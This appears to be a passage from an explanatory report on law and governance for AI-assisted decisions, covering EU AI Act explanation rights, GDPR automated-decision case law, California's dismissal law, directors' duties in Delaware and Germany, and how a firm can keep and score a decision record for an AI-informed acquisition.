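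Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI. As quoted in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, the decision affects a person legally or in a similarly significant way, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to an article on AlgoSoc, the right will probably have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and EU data protection law already provides a similar right.

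The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July, gives companies more time to prepare. It postponed the rules that include Articles 14 and 26, which will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. The law also exempts private companies' existing high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A recruitment tool that a firm installs in 2026 and leaves unchanged could therefore stay outside the Act for years.

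The postponement does not mention Article 86, the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, this right has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply yet, and the exemption for existing systems seems to cover this right too, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

### When a score is already a decision

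The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent or permitted by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

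In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve what the system proposes. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A person's approval is therefore not enough by itself to avoid Article 22, because whether it applies depends on how much their judgement adds.

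In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result (a counterfactual explanation). A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

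The words "actually applied" matter for companies that explain a complex model with a simpler one, because the simpler model, like the rule for the retailer's coupons, is not the procedure the company used.

These judgments concern individuals, so the pump maker's competitor, as a company, can't use them to ask how an LLM valued it. But other parts of the GDPR apply whenever a firm processes personal data. If the sales director types into a prompt the name and plans of the buyer at the competitor's largest customer, the firm needs a lawful basis.

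### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). This is narrower than the ban described in CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, which would cover any reliance on AI to decide to fire someone. Its definition of an automated system is broad enough to include ordinary statistical scores. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

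If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. That person may use the data behind the output or other material, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If they can't corroborate the output, or find it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. The employee may ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

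The reviewer has to find support for the output, so a signature alone is not enough. But they may look for that support in the same data that produced the output, so an error in the data could go unnoticed at both stages. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, the law does not define "primarily relies", and the courts will probably have to settle its meaning.

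The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although public enforcers can seek other remedies. The burden of proof may matter more. Once someone shows that a system played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A firm with no record of the review would find this hard.

Under a second California law, a strategic choice can trigger such duties. From January 2027, a firm whose mass layoff results wholly or substantially from automation must say so in its layoff notices, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The notice must list the jobs affected, the functions being automated and the type of technology. A board can still decide to replace a department with AI.

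### What company law asks of directors

For the purchase itself, the main legal question is whether the directors met their duties to the company. Many large American firms are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely second-guess business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, these courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company.

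A shareholder can rebut this presumption by showing that the board was grossly negligent in how it informed itself. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found against the directors of Trans Union, who had approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute presentation and without a valuation study. A board that approved a €120 million purchase after reading one page of AI output would look similar. Its directors would often not have to pay damages, however, because Delaware has since allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

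Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts chosen with reasonable care by the company. The statute describes such an expert as a "person", which an LLM is not. Directors probably have better protection if the finance director presents a valuation, explains how AI contributed and vouches for the result than if one of them consults a chatbot before the vote.

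Directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after a listeria outbreak killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Delaware courts have been reluctant to extend this duty to ordinary business risk, and in 2009 dismissed such claims against Citigroup's directors over losses from subprime mortgages. A board that lets AI decide on loans or dismissals and never asks for reports probably runs a greater risk under this duty than one that follows bad AI advice on a single acquisition.

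German law also protects business decisions but is stricter about proof. Members of a stock corporation's management board do not breach their duty if they could reasonably assume they were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. In a dispute, they generally have to prove they took due care. The company has five years to bring a claim, or ten if it was listed on a stock exchange at the time of the breach, so the evidence needs to be kept for at least that long.

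In its *ISION* judgment of 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set conditions for relying on legal advice. Managers must give the adviser all the relevant facts, choose one who is independent and qualified, and check whether the advice is plausible. If courts applied the same test to AI, the pump maker's managers would have to show that they told the system about the customer who might leave, or took that fact into account themselves. They would also have to show that they checked the advice, and asking the LLM whether it was sure would not be enough.

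No court in Delaware or Germany appears to have decided whether directors may rely on an AI system as they would on an expert, or how well they must understand it. It also seems undecided whether a board could be careless for ignoring AI advice that turned out to be good. Until courts answer these questions, it is probably safest to use AI output only if a named person has checked it and is willing to defend it.

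### The decision record, field by field

The person who answers for the decision can defend it with a decision record. The table shows what the pump maker might write if it chose the earn-out, which makes the last €12 million depend on the largest customer staying.

| Field | Entry for the purchase |
|---|---|
| Question and model version | Every prompt in full, the model's exact name and version, and the date |
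| Data | The competitor's last accounts and the firm's own sales figures; nothing on customers' plans |
| AI output | The complete answer from every run, including a valuation of €135m and the conditions attached to it |
| Prior human judgements | Seven valuations between €90m and €110m, written before anyone opened the AI's report |
| Checks made | Who confirmed each premise, what they found, and which premises nobody could confirm |
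| Override and reason | €110m plus a later €12m instead of €120m now, because the largest customer may leave |
| Named decider | The board, with each director's vote and reasons; the finance director answers for the AI's share |
| Review date | Two years after signing, or when the largest customer gives notice |

The firm should store the AI's full answers because it may be unable to reproduce them. An LLM can answer the same question differently on another day, and developers withdraw old models. The record's data field should also list important facts that the AI did not have. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether the AI reasoned badly or lacked information, such as the fact that a customer might leave.

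The AI's stated reasons belong in the record as part of its output, but they may not be what produced the recommendation. The directors should record their own reasons in a separate field before the outcome is known. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. If the deal fails, directors who rely on memory may likewise become convinced that they always had doubts about it.

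### Learning from the record

A firm learns little from one acquisition, but each decision contains several forecasts that the firm can score. A common method is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the AI gave a 90 per cent chance that the largest customer would stay and the sales director gave 60 per cent. If the customer leaves, the AI scores $0.9^2=0.81$ and the director $0.6^2=0.36$. If the customer stays, the AI scores 0.01 and the director 0.16.

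Neither result proves who is the better forecaster. But if the firm records six forecasts for each of five large decisions a year, it will have 90 after three years. If the AI gave a 90 per cent chance in 30 of them, about 27 of those events should have happened. If only 18 did, the firm has good reason to trust the system less. Forecasts about the same deal can all fail for the same reason, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than 30 independent forecasts would give.

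The record also lets a reviewer tell a bad decision from bad luck. Hill proposes judging a decision by the evidence reasonably available at the time, the alternatives considered and the capacity to revise it, rather than by its eventual success. The board may have decided well if the customer left because its own factory burned down. But if the customer left as the sales director had warned, and the warning is missing from the record, the firm should find out why it wasn't recorded.

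### Paperwork and defensive writing

A decision record can easily become a form that people fill in after they have decided. An LLM makes this easier because it can write eight plausible entries in seconds, including reasons that no director had. The result may look better than an honest record that leaves "checks made" blank.

People may also write the record to protect themselves. A director who expects a lawsuit can list every conceivable risk, so that the file contains a warning about whatever goes wrong. The board then can't tell which risks the director took seriously. Others may write as little as possible, because a court can order the company to hand the record over. Germany's burden of proof gives managers a good reason to keep records, but it also encourages them to write those records for a judge.

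Research on accountability suggests how to reduce this. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that having to justify oneself improves thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know, and when that audience is well informed and cares about both accuracy and how they reached their opinion. People who find out only after committing themselves tend to defend their decision. The experiments did not involve boards, but they suggest that the pump maker should announce the review before the directors write their valuations, and that the chief executive should say nothing about the deal until they have done so.

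The firm can also limit the record to a few pages, with the AI's output attached, and ask each director for the one or two facts that would change their vote. The reviewer can then look for entries that affected a decision. If no check in the last 20 records changed a price or delayed or stopped a deal, either the firm was exceptionally well prepared each time or people were completing the records as a formality.

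Sometimes the directors can't fill in the important fields honestly, because nobody can say which premises the AI's valuation depends on or whether they hold. Hill suggests that making the commitment smaller or easier to reverse may then be more defensible than adding documents. For the pump maker, that could mean starting with the joint sales agreement instead of the purchase.
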